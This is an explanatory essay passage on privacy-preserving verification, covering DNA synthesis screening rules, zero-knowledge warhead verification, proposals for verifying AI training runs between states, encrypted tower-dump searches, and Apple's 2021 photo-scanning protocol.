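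The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the new policy takes effect in phases and reaches full force in October 2027. Federally funded researchers must buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and run orders through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. An institution can lose its funding for a violation and be ineligible for up to five years.

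SecureDNA's design suits the rule for benchtop machines, where its screening result is final, though for commercial suppliers the result is only advice. Other parts of the policy work against structured transparency. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A screener that can't read an order can report little beyond the supplier's identity and the entry that matched, so the readable details would have to come from the supplier. If the definition of a flagged order is broad, most of these reports will concern legitimate laboratories. None of the duties that NTI describes requires a supplier to use a screener that can't read the orders.

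The policy also leaves out everyone who doesn't take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves customers with and without federal funding may find it simplest to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and a founder of SecureDNA, welcomed the policy as a start and hoped it would push companies to screen every customer (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In the same Chinese-language news report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy covers only newly sold machines. Manufacturers may offer to trade in or buy back old ones but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. A future president could also rewrite the policy, since Congress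 never voted on it.

Congress has two bills. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on January 29, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. It would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules for suppliers. A summary by the tracking site PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists identity checks, audits, and fines of up to $750,000 for companies. The bill would also have suppliers support privacy-preserving checks across companies, which would call for private set intersection or something like it. If it passes, an entire industry would be legally required to use structured transparency. A mandate has broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter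 in favor of one, according to a co-organizer's account in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (October 2024) covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but compliance is voluntary. By August 2026, ministers were considering a legal duty to screen orders, verify customers and inform the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

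The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The rules would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Benchtop synthesis machines would need built-in screening. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect it to be adopted in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

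China and India have large markets and no national screening policy, although BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, belong to the voluntary consortium. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could lead many foreign suppliers to screen their orders. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and any foreign company that wants their business would have to comply. They think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than it fits the present policy, which covers only buyers with federal grants.

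By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these goals would be a great improvement on 69 suppliers in 700. But up to a fifth of suppliers could still be failing to screen both, which falls short of the complete coverage that Bostrom thinks the threat of a pandemic weapon would require.

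## Zero-knowledge checks between states: warheads and AI training runs

SecureDNA works because most of its users want it to work, but a government inspecting a rival's nuclear weapons can't count on that. It has to assume that the host may present a fake, and the host has to assume that the inspectors would like to copy the real weapon. Leaked design details could help others build better weapons and could weaken a state's confidence in its own deterrent.

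Past treaties avoided this problem by counting the things that carry warheads, such as submarines and missile silos. According to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), the American and Russian arsenals shrank from more than 60,000 warheads to about 16,000 without anyone verifying what the warheads contained. New START, the most recent of these treaties, expired in February 2026. It limited only deployed long-range weapons, not warheads in storage. A treaty limiting stored warheads would require inspectors to tell a real warhead from a fake in a sealed container.

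The traditional answer is an "information barrier," a machine that measures the warhead in detail but shows the inspector only a green or red light. This raises the recursive oversight problem again, because both sides have to trust the machine as a third party. The host worries that it stores or leaks the measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that a modern chip has millions of components about 50 nanometers across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

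### A blank picture

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in *Nature* that does not need the machine. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, and it proves that one object is practically identical to another. According to the technical-report version, *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, nobody measures the sensitive information, so nobody has to hide it.

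*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) introduced the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals agree, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't tell what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

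For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto an array of detectors, making an image like an X-ray, which would normally reveal the design. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible, lasting bubble. The detector has no electronics to tamper with, and the host can put bubbles in it before the inspection by exposing it to neutrons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013) describes the procedure in detail.

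Suppose the two sides agree on a target of 1,000 bubbles per detector, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in the way. At one position in the array, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to produce 700. The host knows this and secretly preloads that detector with 300 bubbles, so the total comes to 1,000. The host also preloads every other detector with the number it would need to reach the target with a genuine warhead in place. All the detectors then end up at about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture.

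A fake that adds 800 bubbles at that position produces 1,100. Counts like these vary around their average with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average, here about 32, so the fake is about three standard deviations off. About one in 600 readings of a genuine item would be that far off. One such reading isn't conclusive, because an array of 367 detectors, the size in the 2013 design, would produce at least one in over 40 percent of honest inspections. The inspector therefore judges all the readings together. In computer simulations, Glaser and his co-authors replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead ones. They set the test so that it wrongly failed 5 percent of genuine items, which could then be tested again. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed fewer than 1 percent of the fakes.

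An inspector can't learn anything about the warhead from the average of 1,000, but might from the scatter. If the host preloaded exactly 300 bubbles every time, all the variation would come from the 700 added by neutrons passing through the warhead. The standard deviation would be about 26 instead of 32, and an inspector with enough readings could square it to recover the 700. So the preload also has to be random, with an average of 300 and the natural scatter of a neutron count, which follows a Poisson distribution. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so counts averaging 300 and 700 produce the same distribution of totals as counts averaging 900 and 100. The inspector could therefore have generated equally informative numbers without measuring the warhead.

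### Choosing the detectors at the last minute

A host with a fake could preload 200 bubbles instead of 300 so that the fake's total still came to exactly 1,000. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead that she already believes to be genuine. The host prepares two preloaded detectors for each position, and she chooses which detector goes with which object.

| Object in the beam | Detector preloaded with 300 | Detector preloaded with 200 |
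| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine reference, adds 700 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Fake, adds 800 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

If the host preloads both detectors with 300, the fake fails. If he prepares one of each, he gets away with it only when the inspector happens to pair them the way he hoped, which is half the time. When she pairs them the other way, both objects fail. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector 50 percent confidence after one round and 95 percent after five. (The exact chance of surviving five rounds by luck is 1 in 32.)

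Testing more objects at once improves the inspector's odds of catching a cheat. Suppose the host presents nine fakes along with one genuine reference, and preloads the detectors to match. He succeeds only if the reference gets the one genuine preload, a chance of 1 in 10. If the test also overlooks a wrong pairing 10 percent of the time, he escapes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. The 81 percent chance of being caught may be enough to deter a government with a treaty to lose. It wouldn't deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but these checks are between governments.

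The host's secrecy also depends on the host being honest. When an object doesn't match, the picture is no longer blank, and the inspector learns something about the preload or the object. An honest host avoids this leak as long as the equipment works perfectly.

### From metal cubes to weapon assemblies

Sébastien Philippe, then a graduate student, led an experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory to test the idea, as Princeton University (2016) reported. Two-inch aluminum and steel cubes under an aluminum hood stood in for the warhead. The team fired 14 MeV neutrons at them from one direction and recorded the neutrons with a row of seven preloaded bubble detectors. They repeated each measurement ten times and added up the counts, for an effective target of 1,191 bubbles.

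An item identical to the reference gave a result well within chance variation (P = 0.47). Three of the four fakes tested, made by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one, produced results that a genuine item would give less than once in a quadrillion tries. The subtlest fake had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would give a result that bad about once in 77 tries, so whether this fake fails depends on the threshold the two sides have agreed on. More repetitions would clearly distinguish it from a genuine item. The experiment showed that the physics works on simple shapes, but it used no nuclear material and only one orientation and one neutron energy.

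Neutrons at 14 MeV reveal shape well. A group at MIT developed a method that is also sensitive to isotopes, beginning with *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). A later version, described in Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), uses slower neutrons. Each isotope absorbs these at characteristic energies, so depleted uranium can't pass for weapons-grade uranium. The host hides the composition by placing a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, and uses the same foil for the reference and the candidate. With a large neutron beam facility, a comparison can take less than an hour.

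The equipment has since become portable. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026) describes a device with a two-meter flight path. With up to two hours of data, its developers estimated uranium enrichment to within 5 percent and plutonium composition to within 6 percent. Because the raw data reveal this much, no host would let an inspector take them home.

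Kowitt and colleagues therefore built a counter that discards most of the data before anyone can record it. It has no software, only about 500 ordinary electronic parts, all large enough to inspect. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the circuit can select neutrons of a given energy by counting only during a short window. One window covers neutrons at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly, and a second covers an energy where it doesn't. The inspector gets the two counts and compares their ratio with the reference. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The test used flat plates, and the team hasn't yet tried plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

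This design also provides unusually good control over who can change the rule. Both governments would agree on the windows in the treaty, and moving one takes a physical adjustment to the circuit, which is much easier to notice than a software update. To guard against sabotage, the inspectors could supply ten copies of the device and let the host take eight apart. If the inspectors had tampered with two, the chance that those were the two left intact would be 1 in 45.

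Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories sees a weakness in both the Princeton and MIT methods. The host puts a secret into the equipment, either a preload or a foil, and then has to keep the inspector from examining it. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau 2025) describes an alternative with no secret inside. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single radiation detector, and a patterned mask rotates around the detector. Half of the mask is the inverse of the other half, so it lets through from one object whatever it blocks from the other. If the objects are identical, the count stays constant as the mask turns. The inspectors can open up the whole instrument, and during the measurement they learn only whether the count has crossed an upper or lower limit.

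*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes twenty laboratory trials in which alarms for mismatched objects went off about as often as the team's models predicted. In August 2025 the Sandia team took a neutron version and a gamma-ray version to the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas. They measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies," which are much closer to real weapons than metal cubes are because they contain a weapon's physics package, though not the high explosives or electrical components. Marleau reports that both instruments could tell a matching pair from a mismatched one. The plan allowed the team to construct the matching case from two separate measurements of one object, and they probably did, since they had only two assemblies.

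### The reference warhead and the hidden warhead

In September 2014 Sandia convened a panel of specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control to look for problems in the Princeton proposal. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker et al., 2015) concluded that the proof depends on the reference warhead being genuine. The method shows only that objects match, so a set of empty containers would pass.

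Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector picks, because a country is unlikely to keep dud warheads on its missiles. The panel noted that a suspicious rival might still suspect that a fake had been planted there. Picking several warheads from a large missile field and showing that they match would make this less plausible. Somebody then has to guard the reference for as long as the treaty lasts. In the framework's terms, seals and guards provide the input verification, which the mathematics can't.

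The panel also found ways an honest host could reveal secrets by accident. If the warhead sat slightly out of position, its edges would show up in the picture. If the beam failed to turn on, the inspector would see the entire preload. Small, consistent errors could add up over many inspections and reveal the design. One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can see that something is off but not where.

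A zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part, because a transcript would be easy to fake. But two governments that disarm may well want to convince everybody else too.

The most serious gap is that the protocol covers only what the host presents for inspection. A country could dismantle a thousand real warheads in front of inspectors, pass every test, and keep fifty hidden in a tunnel. Better detectors would not reveal the hidden warheads. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state, so the field's methods also remain unused in practice.

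### Proving how an AI model was trained

Some researchers want governments to be able to check each other's AI development in a similar way. States might agree, for example, that nobody may deploy a powerful model widely before testing whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Each state would want evidence that the others comply, but none would hand over its models, code or training data. The evidence would have to come from the training run, the months-long process in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights.

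Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the starting point for much of this work. In Shavit's scheme, software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer keeps enough records to prove which training run produced them. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can secretly collect enough untracked chips for a large run.

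The records can serve as proof because someone else can repeat the training computation. An inspector picks a stretch between two saved sets of weights, reruns it with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result matches the later set. She only has to rerun a sample of the stretches. If 5 percent of them are false, a random sample of 60 will include at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time. As with the bubble detectors, the developer has to commit to the records before learning which stretches the inspector will choose.

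Anyone who checks a training run by rerunning part of it needs the weights and the data, so the check isn't zero-knowledge. In principle, a developer could instead provide a cryptographic proof of the entire run. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than the run itself, and large training runs are already among the biggest computations anyone performs, so this is impractical at present. SecureDNA avoids this problem because it only has to compare short strings.

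Most proposals therefore rely on sealed hardware. The inspector's rerun would happen on a small cluster of computers that both sides guard, and the inspector would learn only the verdict. This is an information barrier, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston set out to avoid, and both sides would again have to trust chips that they can't fully inspect. The Princeton method worked because neutron counts add up, and nobody has found a similarly easy method for AI training.

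*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, a state would show that its models came from the training it described and have the properties the rule requires. It would also have to account for all the computing in its known data centers, and other states would need some assurance that it has no hidden ones.

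Baker and colleagues describe six mostly independent ways to get this evidence. Chips could log their own activity, devices on the cables could record the data that passes between chips, and power meters could show whether the electricity used matches the declared work. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Some security features of the kind the chips would need are already common, and the three human methods could start with relatively little preparation. The cable devices and jointly guarded clusters still need substantial development. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until there is much more research and testing, but they think all six could eventually work.

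*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly describes methods that check the code on a chip as zero-knowledge in principle but immature, and treats the access they require as a security risk. It also discusses a cruder option, limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, while a finished model can run on slower ones. A limit could therefore block large training runs without anyone looking at the work, and existing technology could probably enforce it. The paper lists numerous drawbacks but considers the approach promising.

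The problem of the reference warhead has a counterpart here. A government might prove that a training run stayed below some number of operations, but the model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues say it remains difficult to choose technical rules that achieve their purpose. Better algorithms make this harder because the same chips can produce a more capable model each year. A hidden stock of chips therefore becomes more useful over time, unlike a hidden warhead.

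Developers can also spread training across many small sites. A site below the monitoring threshold may use too little power and emit too little heat to stand out, and inspectors who found one might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. To find hidden sites, a government would have to fall back on ordinary surveillance through network monitoring, informants and spies, which has none of the protections that the warhead protocol gives an honest host.

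Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power. They warn especially about devices that can shut chips down as well as monitor them, since whoever controls the switch could disable a rival's data centers. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

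## Searching phone and tax records without collecting them

Police looking for an unknown robber can search records about everybody who was nearby. The FBI did this in the High Country Bandits case, a series of American bank robberies. It obtained "tower dumps," which list every phone that connected to a particular cell tower during a particular period, for the times and places of three robberies. The lists covered about 150,000 people, according to *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016). Only one phone had been at all three banks at the right times. The FBI arrested its owner and proved that he was one of the robbers.

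The FBI also ended up with the phone numbers of about 150,000 other people. As far as Segal and colleagues know, it arrested only the man whose phone was on every list. But there was no established way to hold the FBI to account for the rest of the data, so the researchers can't tell whether it kept the other numbers, investigated any of them or passed them to other agencies.

Investigators needed one phone number from all these records. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, had already shown how to find it without reading the other numbers. Their method is a form of private set intersection in which several government agencies must cooperate.

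### Matching lists that nobody can read

A repository holds the phone records, encrypted with the keys of every participating agency, so no agency can read them alone. This first layer of encryption uses ElGamal, which adds fresh randomness each time it encrypts a phone number, so the same number looks different wherever it appears. A thief who copied the repository couldn't tell that one phone had been at two banks.

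To find matches, though, the agencies need identical entries to look identical when encrypted. They therefore convert the records to Pohlig-Hellman encryption, which always gives the same result for the same number and key. Each agency in turn removes its own ElGamal layer and adds a Pohlig-Hellman layer with a temporary key. The other agencies' layers keep the records unreadable throughout.

The conversion works because an agency can add its Pohlig-Hellman layer, which means raising a number to a secret power k, without seeing the number. An ElGamal encryption of a number m is a pair, (gʳ, m·hʳ), where r is random, g is a public number and h is the agencies' combined public key. Raising both halves to the power k gives (gʳᵏ, mᵏ·hʳᵏ), which is a valid encryption of mᵏ.

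This example shows the matching step with three lists of four phones each and leaves out the ElGamal layer. As in the SecureDNA example, the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The three agencies' temporary keys are 3, 5 and 7.

| List | Phones near the bank | The same phones under all three keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bank | 3, 4, 9, 13 | 16, 2, 3, 6 |
| Second bank | 2, 6, 9, 16 | 18, 12, 3, 4 |
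| Third bank | 8, 9, 12, 16 | 13, 3, 9, 4 |

Phone 9 becomes 16 under the first key (9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16), then 6 under the second and 3 under the third. If the agencies applied their keys in the opposite order, it would become 4, then 12, and still end up as 3. Because 3 is the only encrypted value on all three lists, the agencies remove their layers of encryption from it and recover 9.

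Phone 16 was near two of the banks. The agencies can see that the second and third lists share an encrypted 4, but they can't tell whose phone it is. They delete the temporary keys at the end, which also keeps anyone from matching the leftover entries against those from a later search.

The agencies count the matches before opening any of them. If there are many more than they expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant. Three robberies in distant towns should produce very few matches, while three along the same commuter highway might produce thousands. The agencies can also limit how many people a single warrant may identify, and record how often they use such warrants.

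The 2014 version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries on three computers. The 2016 version handled many entries in parallel on better hardware and took 10.5 minutes. Even the slower time would add little delay to an investigation that takes days.

Segal and colleagues also adapted the idea to "contact chaining," in which investigators start with a suspect and look at whom he called, whom those people called, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people. A suspect who calls a pizza restaurant is two steps from everyone else who recently called it. In the encrypted version, phone companies supply the contacts in a form that no single agency can read, and the agencies decrypt only those that also appear on another list, such as a tower dump. Producing 27,000 encrypted entries took less than two minutes.

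### What the encryption leaves to politics

"Without collecting" needs some qualification, because the phone companies still have everyone's records in readable form and somebody has to keep the encrypted copies. Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, acknowledge that the records must be specially formatted, encrypted under several keys and stored by an approved custodian. Some critics told them that no government would pay for all this to support one kind of search. They reply that set intersection is a sensible place to start because police use it routinely.

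The protocol's designers also concede that a compliant court could set the limit on matches so high that the agencies could open every record. The protocol has no way to check whether a limit is reasonable. The designers therefore propose an openness principle, which requires any process that uses private information about people who aren't suspects to be public and unclassified, so that citizens can read and challenge it. A secret process may use only public information, or targets' private information that investigators obtained with a warrant through an open process. Investigators can still keep the details of a particular case secret.

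The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a privacy-preserving way to search phone records could help keep networks from changing to produce fewer of them. Engineers may someday be able to route calls without creating so many revealing records. Police who depend on those records would have a reason to resist the change, and private searches would make resistance easier by removing part of the case for it. Feigenbaum and Ford call this "function drag," a term they credit to Paul Syverson. They accept that the risk is real but still favor the research because governments will continue to search such records.

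### Comparing tax declarations

A tax office can look for pairs of records that should match but don't. Under a value-added tax, when one company sells to another, the seller normally declares the sale and owes tax on it, while the buyer declares the purchase and deducts that tax from its own bill. If the buyer declares a purchase that the seller never reported, one of them has made a mistake or is cheating. The tax office could find these mismatches by collecting every company's invoices, but it would then also see who supplies whom and at what price.

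In 2015 Bogdanov and his colleagues described how Estonia could make the comparison with secure multi-party computation. Suppose a seller declares €8,000 in sales to a buyer who claims €10,000 in purchases. Each company splits its figure into three shares, one for each of three servers, as the hospitals did with their case counts. The seller's shares are 3,100, 1,500 and 3,400, and the buyer's are 2,600, 6,300 and 1,100. (A real system would use random shares from a much larger range.) Each server subtracts the seller's share from the buyer's. The results, −500, 4,800 and −2,300, add up to the €2,000 discrepancy, though no server has seen either declaration. The servers can also hide the size of the discrepancy by jointly multiplying it by a secret random number before they reveal the result. The result is then zero only if the declarations agree.

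Garfinkel said in 2018 that he believed the Estonian government had used the protocol. A single trial would count as use, so his remark is weak evidence that the tax office ever relied on it.

The comparison also depends on at least one of the companies being honest. Two companies that agree to report the same false figure would pass, because the comparison checks only whether their declarations match. It would also flag companies that have done nothing wrong but record the same invoice in different months.

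### Whether a filtered search is still a search

American courts have recently begun to restrict tower dumps and similar searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant that is based on probable cause and specifies what the police may search. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in phone company records of their movements, but it declined to rule on tower dumps.

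The Supreme Court of the United States returned to location data on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000 in 2019, and the police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to supply location data for phones within 150 meters of the credit union. Google first gave the police an hour of data on 19 users without names, then two hours of data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

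This procedure resembles structured transparency, since the police learned only three names. But it depended on Google's staff and policies instead of encryption. The middle stage also revealed unnamed users' movements, including trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Knowing which house a phone returns to may be enough to identify its owner.

The Court held that the police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though it covered only two hours. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, before the Court ruled, it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these requests. The move protects bystanders more thoroughly than an encrypted search would, but it also prevents the police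 from using Google's records to find the robber.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* did not specifically address tower dumps, and lower courts disagree about them. A federal court in Michigan found that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in five hours of tower data. In *United States v. Spurlock*, a federal court in Nevada held that tower-dump warrants are unconstitutional general warrants but still let prosecutors use the evidence, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey appellate court sets constitutional limits on tower dump warrants*. The search collected data on 1,686 other people, TechStory reports. *Spurlock* is now before the Ninth Circuit, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief on November 3, 2026, according to Crocker's *We're Asking the Ninth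 Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional* (2026).

A Mississippi case comes closest to the question that an encrypted search would raise. FBI agents investigating gang violence asked for tower dumps in February 2025, and a magistrate judge refused. In June they made a narrower request, which Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) describes. It covered 10 to 30 minutes of records from each of six locations, and only phones that had connected to at least two of the towers. The agents wanted almost the same result that Segal and colleagues' protocol computes, but without the encryption.

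The magistrate refused again. He objected, in a passage quoted in Court Watch's *DOJ denied yet again*, that the government would have obtained and searched the bystanders' data to discard it. On August 5, 2026, District Judge Carlton Reeves upheld the refusal and ruled that no tower-dump warrant can be constitutional. He accepted that the technique is "uniquely effective" when the same people commit crimes in several places. But phone companies would have to search every record they hold to find the overlap, and he held that narrowing the results afterward can't justify a search that was too broad when it began.

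Encryption addresses the magistrate's objection much better than the judge's. Under the protocol, the agencies would hold bystanders' records only in a form that none of them could read alone. But the computation would still process every record, and if that makes a search too general, hiding the records doesn't help. The Colorado Supreme Court took a more favorable view of filtering in 2023, in a case about people who had searched Google for a particular address. It held that the size of the database did not by itself make the warrant too broad, because the search terms greatly reduced the intrusion. By that reasoning, a search that reveals only the phones on every list should be easier to defend than an ordinary tower dump.

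Reeves's decision doesn't bind other courts. On November 30 the Justice Department asked the Fifth Circuit to dismiss its appeal, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026), so that court may not rule on the question soon. Federal agents elsewhere have kept requesting tower dumps, including in investigations of nonviolent crimes. Court Watch's *Judge rules tower dumps search inherently unconstitutional* mentions a 2026 request in an investigation of vandalism at an aviation facility in Vermont.

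### What the search needs to begin

The bank search works only after a crime has happened, because each robbery supplies the time and place for one list. Narrowing down the suspects usually takes several robberies. Suppose a region has five million phones, 50,000 of them are near each bank during a robbery, and people move around independently. After three robberies, about 500 phones would appear on any two of the lists by coincidence, and about five would appear on all three. After a single attack, the police would have one list of 50,000 phones and nothing to compare it with, and before the first attack they would have no list.

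Anyone who knows how the search works can also avoid it by leaving their phone at home. Feigenbaum and Ford accept that the rule of law will sometimes let a criminal escape surveillance, and they think upholding it is worth that risk. That is reasonable for bank robbery, but much harder to accept for a pathogen that could kill billions of people.

The tax comparison is closer to preventive monitoring, since a tax office could run it every month on every company without suspecting anyone. But it works only because two records of the same sale should match. Someone who buys glass, metal and a battery to build Bostrom's easy bomb creates no mismatch. The police could instead look for people who appear on several lists of suspicious purchases or visits, but they would first have to know which combination to look for.

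## Scanning private phones: Apple's 2021 plan and the EU proposal

People who trade photographs of child sexual abuse often share images that investigators have already identified. A detector can therefore look for particular images, much as SecureDNA looks for particular pathogens, and nobody has to decide in advance which combinations of behavior are suspicious. Many companies already search for these images on their own servers, but they can't search end-to-end encrypted messages, which are readable only on the sender's and recipient's devices.

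Client-side scanning software checks a photo or message on the user's own device before the device encrypts or sends it. In August 2021 Apple announced a carefully limited version that could have run on more than a billion devices. It gave up the plan sixteen months later, after heavy criticism. In 2022 the EU began trying to make scanning compulsory and met many of the same objections.

### Apple's design, step by step

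The plan covered only photos that users uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, and would have started in the United States. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the first step, a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which gives visually similar pictures the same number even after somebody crops or resizes one or turns it black and white. The hashes in SecureDNA change completely if the input changes at all, so cropping a photo would be enough to avoid a match.

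The list came from child-safety organizations, mainly the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which may legally hold such images in the United States. Apple would receive only the hashes, encrypt them with a secret key, and include the resulting table in the operating system on every phone.

The phone must not be able to determine whether a photo matches, because an abuser could then test pictures to learn what was on the list. Apple must not learn anything about photos that don't match. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains how one calculation meets both requirements. As in the earlier examples, the arithmetic below keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

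Apple's secret key is 3. It publishes the number 2 and also 2³ = 8, which lets phones use the key without knowing it. One listed image has the number 3. Apple raises this number to the power of its key, which gives 3³ = 27, and divides by 23. It stores the remainder, 4, in that image's slot in the table.

1. A phone holding a copy of the listed image also gets the number 3, goes to the same slot and finds the 4. It picks two random exponents, here 2 and 4.
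2. It computes 3² × 2⁴ = 144, which leaves 6, and sends the 6 to Apple.
3. It computes 4² × 8⁴ = 65,536, which leaves 9, and encrypts a message to Apple with 9 as the key.
4. Apple raises the 6 to its secret power. 6³ = 216, which leaves 9, so Apple can open the message.

Suppose another phone holds a harmless photo with the number 13 that happens to lead to the same slot. Using the same exponents, the phone computes 13² × 2⁴ = 2,704, sends the remainder, 13, and again encrypts with 9. Apple computes 13³ = 2,197 and gets a remainder of 12, which is the wrong key. Both phones follow the same steps, and if the numbers are realistically large, neither can tell without Apple's secret key whether the 4 in the table belongs to its own photo.

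Apple called the encrypted message a safety voucher, and the phone attaches one to every photo it uploads. Each voucher has two layers of encryption. The calculation above protects the outer layer, which Apple can open if the photo matches. The inner layer holds a low-resolution copy of the photo. Its key is the same for every photo in the account, and the phone never sends out the whole key at once.

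Apple's design protects that key with threshold secret sharing, the same method that SecureDNA uses to divide a key among its servers. The phone hides the account key in a curve and puts one point of the curve inside each outer layer. Every matching photo gives Apple one point. Apple planned a threshold of about 30 matches. With fewer points, it can't work out the key or see any of the pictures.

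Apple could still count the outer layers it had opened and learn that somebody had, say, four matches. To prevent this, the phone sometimes uploads a dummy voucher that opens like a match but contains a random point. In Decentralized Thoughts' example, Apple can open the outer layers of 95 vouchers from one account but can't tell which 25 are real matches and which 70 are dummies. Once there are enough real matches, an error-correcting method picks out the points that lie on a common curve.

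Apple (2021) slightly overstated the system's privacy when it wrote in its security review that its servers would learn nothing about any photo in an account below the threshold. According to *The Apple PSI System*, the formal description by Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), the server learns which vouchers fail to open and gets a list of photos that are either matches or dummies. How much this reveals depends on how many dummies the phone sends.

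Above the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, secret perceptual hash. Human reviewers would then look at the copies. If they saw child abuse, they would close the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. Users could appeal.

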